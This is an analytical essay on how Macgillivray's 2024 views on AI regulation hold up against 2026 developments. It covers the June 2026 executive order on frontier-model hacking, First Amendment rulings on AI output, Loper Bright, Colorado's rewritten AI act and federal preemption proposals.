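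Followers can keep up partly because they avoid much of the leaders' spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research, much of which a competitor can skip once it learns what worked. The expensive future and the cheap one have therefore both partly arrived, since only a few companies can lead but several more can offer something similar within a year. Macgillivray advised against assuming either one, and that advice has held up well.

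The AI leader who expected progress to continue made the better guess about AI's trajectory. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other models have improved by 6 points a year. Much of the progress therefore came from a new method, which supports Macgillivray's remark that AI advances by finding the limits of one approach and inventing another. He was right that nobody could predict the path, but anyone who took his doubts as a reason to expect a slowdown would have been wrong.

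Hacking is the hardest test for his approach. In 2024 he wrote that the scariest potential abilities might arrive with the next models, some generations later, or never. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit hidden flaws in real software on its own. Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* says researchers have already reproduced similar reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months.

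Half a year is very little time to pass a law and staff an agency, so a government that had waited for evidence of this ability would have had to act almost at once. That favors Winter and Bullock's advice to build capacity early. But Macgillivray also wanted an adaptable agency in place, which Congress never created, so the short timeline counts less against his position.

### The June 2026 executive order

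President Trump responded to the new hacking ability with an executive order on June 2, 2026. Its section on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The section explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

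Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to require a license before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On June 26 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the program voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

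The order's coverage depends on what a model can do, not on who built it, so on paper it does not assume a concentrated market. In practice, its plan for frontier models relies heavily on one. Early access helps only if the government can find the developers, they agree to take part, and nobody else soon offers the same ability. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that when Trump planned to sign an earlier version in May, the White House invited the leaders of just five companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

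The arrangement could also concentrate the market. Large developers will help design the framework and choose the partners who get early access, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that this could entrench them. Open-weight models are harder to control because a developer cannot recall one after publishing it. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

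Macgillivray's essay does not rule out such an order. He objected to treating controls on a few companies as a substitute for broader rules. The order is defensible as a way to gain time, since a month's head start is useful to defenders when open models are half a year behind. But it does not address AI in housing or insurance, where he wanted a higher standard.

The rest of the order depends less on who builds the models. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes fixes, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. These measures protect people whether an attacker uses a leading company's model or a free one. Ferren expects the hard part to be getting fixes installed, particularly at poorly funded places such as school districts and water plants, after large cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce.

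## His 2024 interview and later posts

Rozenshtein and colleagues interviewed Macgillivray in July 2024 and asked how much of his AI plan would be possible under American law. He warned them that he hadn't been a lawyer "in an awfully long time". In the machine-generated transcript, he credits a point about large platforms to "Mike Mazek", almost certainly Mike Masnick, founder of the technology news site Techdirt.

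### Free speech and AI output

Rozenshtein described two extreme views of how the First Amendment applies to AI. On one view, an AI model is a machine like a toaster, and regulating it raises no free speech question. On the other, AI consists of computer code, and code is speech. Supporters of the second view can cite the *Bernstein* cases of the 1990s, about the right to publish encryption software, and Apple's argument that the FBI could not make it write code to unlock an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting. Macgillivray said he held neither view. He expected courts to decide case by case, which he called "an annoying lawyerly way of saying it depends".

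He was more definite about misinformation. He thought people were right to worry about AI's effect on it, but said the government lacks the legal tools to deal with it. In his view, people too often blame technology companies or Congress when the First Amendment is the real obstacle.

The case law mostly supports him. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. A majority of the justices refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it was false. The government can still punish fraud, perjury and defamation, where the lie does a specific kind of harm. A law against misinformation in general is not limited to such harms. It also restricts speech based on its content, so the government usually has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

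California lost a case of this kind in 2025. The state had banned people from distributing certain deceptive, digitally altered material about candidates around elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and a federal judge struck the law down that August.

The free speech defense did less well in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. In her view, the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She did allow the company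 to assert its users' right to receive speech. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

The two rulings are compatible because Kohls was using AI to express his own opinion, whereas nobody at Character Technologies chose the words its chatbot sent. This is close to the case-by-case treatment Macgillivray expected, although two trial court rulings are weak evidence that he was right.

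Rights-based policy should meet fewer First Amendment problems than rules on misinformation, because most of it regulates decisions rather than speech. Turning down a tenant because of a computer's score is conduct, even if it also expresses something. Duties to explain decisions are easier to challenge because they compel speech. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, courts have often let government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services, so a requirement to tell applicants that software ranked their applications would probably survive. Requiring companies to state views on contested subjects is riskier. In September 2024 an appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation.

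### Agency power after *Loper Bright*

Macgillivray's plan needs an agency that can adjust its rules as AI changes. The Supreme Court made that harder on June 28, 2024, less than four weeks before the interview came out.

For forty years after the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have chosen another. In *Loper Bright*, herring fishing companies objected to paying for the observers the government put on their boats. The statute allowed the observers but did not expressly require these boats to pay for them. Lower courts sided with the agency, but the Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive and must respect discretion that Congress has given it.

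The major questions doctrine covers powers of great economic or political importance. As Rozenshtein summarized it, if a statute is ambiguous about whether an agency gets a big new power, courts will read it as withholding that power. The Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), refusing to let the Environmental Protection Agency use an old clean air provision to move the country's electricity supply away from coal. Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Rozenshtein pointed out that anyone who thinks AI will be a huge part of the economy has to expect courts to treat its regulation as a major question.

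Macgillivray objected mainly that agencies could no longer predict what standard a court would apply to their work, and he quoted a line from the legal podcast *Strict Scrutiny*, "precedent is for suckers". He expected this to make governing harder under either party, and it has. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could not use an emergency powers statute to impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

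*Loper Bright* itself contains a good counterargument to Macgillivray on predictability. Chief Justice Roberts argued that *Chevron* had made the law unstable, because each new administration could replace its predecessor's reading of a statute with its own. That instability made compliance harder. But a flexible AI agency would sometimes need to change its reading as the technology changed, so the decision hurts Macgillivray's plan even if Roberts was right about stability.

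In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas, citing *Loper Bright*, threw out a rule made by the Federal Trade Commission, Macgillivray's example of a suitable agency. The rule banned most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from moving to a rival firm. The judge held that Congress had never given the commission power to make such rules about unfair competition. The commission dropped its appeal a year later. It has a separate and clearer power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. That power would fit tenant screening better, but Congress attached slow procedures to it.

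Congress could rescue the plan with an explicit statute. It would have to name an agency and authorize it to make binding rules for automated systems used in, for example, housing and insurance. The statute would list the rights itself and expressly leave the details to the agency. It might give every rejected applicant a right to a meaningful explanation, and require the agency to define "meaningful explanation" by rule and revisit the definition every three years. A judge would then be reviewing power that Congress had plainly granted. Congress must also give an agency some principle to follow, but that requirement is still fairly easy to meet. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a phone and internet subsidy program that the Federal Communications Commission runs on quite general instructions. The 1975 fuel economy law, Macgillivray's own model, is a decent template because it told the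 Department of Transportation to set standards at the "maximum feasible" level and listed what the department had to consider.

Congress has since passed a clear statute on one of the current harms on his list. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act, but Congress fixed the main duty itself and left the agency little to adjust. The act therefore follows the rights part of his plan but not the part that calls for flexibility.

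### State laws modeled on the Blueprint

Macgillivray told his interviewers that it was "probably very good" that states were experimenting. He called it "awesome" that some had essentially taken the Blueprint and tried to implement it, but didn't name them. The closest match is a 2023 New York bill that would have created an "artificial intelligence bill of rights" with nearly the same list of protections. The legislature did not pass it that session.

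Enacted state laws take less from the Blueprint, and a resemblance doesn't prove that it was the source. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring and similar decisions. California's privacy agency adopted rules that will let people opt out of some automated decisions from January 2027. Connecticut employers have had to disclose since October 2026 whether AI played a part in certain mass layoffs, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

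Colorado went furthest, with a law enacted two months before the interview. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the 2024 act as the first in the nation to regulate AI in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. The act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and provided for notice, explanation and appeal. Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated "reservations", and the legislature later postponed it to June 30, 2026.

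The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. On April 27 a federal court blocked enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the court's action a temporary restraining order, while Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) calls it a stay. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor had signed it by May 14.

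The new law keeps many of the Blueprint's protections for individuals. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a person must get clear notice when dealing with a system that materially influences a decision about, for example, a lease or a loan. If the decision goes against her, she must get a plain description of the system's role within 30 days of it. She can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review. Developers must tell their customers about a system's intended uses and known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

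Legislators dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the requirements for risk management programs and annual impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). That is a serious loss in cases like the health-care algorithm, where only a comparison between groups exposed the bias. A duty to prevent discrimination gives developers and users a reason to make that comparison themselves. Older discrimination laws still apply in Colorado, but someone has to discover a disparity before they can sue over it.

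The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, so Colorado has no general AI act in force in early December 2026. The attorney general issued interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups also complained about the timetable. The complaint is reasonable, since companies may see the final rules only shortly before they have to follow them. The xAI case could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and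 Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Federal efforts to override the states

Macgillivray said that leaving AI to "a bunch of states seems wrong" and that without a federal approach the United States could not properly discuss regulation with other countries. He didn't say whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. A federal law can be a floor, which lets states add protections, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The main federal proposals since 2025 have been closer to ceilings.

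The first big attempt was a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *AI Newsletter Q1 2026* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, against what he called "the most onerous and excessive" state laws. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a judge to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress to pass a new statute.

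The administration joined xAI's suit in Colorado, and in March 2026 it published a framework for a uniform national policy. Its campaign against state AI laws has not been entirely consistent. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) relayed a report that the White House had told OpenAI it could support state-level regulation. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), a further federal proposal against state laws in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

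Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4 that would override some state laws for three years. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to the text quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording seems to allow laws about how landlords or employers use AI, which would leave most of Colorado's new act intact. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

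Whether the override would serve Macgillivray's aims depends largely on how much state law it displaces. A federal duty to prevent catastrophes would meet his call for national action on a risk that states handle badly, but it would not help a tenant whom a screening program wrongly rejects. If Congress also canceled state rights to explanation and review without replacing them, that tenant would be worse off than under the patchwork of state laws Macgillivray complained about.

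### Platform rules and coding with AI

Near the end of the interview, Perault asked what Macgillivray would have done differently in industry. He replied that people wrongly imagine there is one ideal set of platform rules "out there somewhere" that a company only has to discover. Twitter grew more important in people's lives, and its users found new ways to mistreat one another, such as brigading, in which a group swarms a target. The rules that had suited the early service no longer worked. He doubted that anyone could run platforms of that size well, a point he credited to Masnick.

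For the same reason, he prefers AI rules that lawmakers keep revising. But he noted that companies can change their rules very quickly, while legislatures rarely can. Colorado also gives reason for caution. Under pressure from a lawsuit and from industry, the state rewrote its AI act before the act had applied to any decision, so the revision could not draw on experience of how the original worked.

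In 2025 posts on coding with AI tools, Macgillivray compared the practice with "waterfall" development, in which a team finishes each stage, from requirements through design to code and testing, before starting the next. A programmer who writes a long specification and hands it to an AI tool to build is working in a similar way. The usual objection to waterfall is that mistakes surface late. *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, by pragdave, points out that Winston Royce, whose 1970 paper popularized the diagram of the stages, had himself warned that an error found near the end may come from many steps back. Others were making the comparison at the time, including Reed (2025) in *Waterfall in 15 Minutes or Your Money Back*. Reed's title suggests one reason the old method might work better now: a team that can repeat the whole sequence in minutes loses little by starting again.

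Macgillivray's remarks about programming are weak evidence that he would draw a parallel to regulation, with final rules as the equivalent of waterfall development and an adaptable agency as the remedy. His reposts on the social network Bluesky are weaker evidence still, since people share things for many reasons besides agreement. He appears to have made no policy statement of his own in 2026, so his opinion of Colorado's retreat and the drafts in Congress is unknown.
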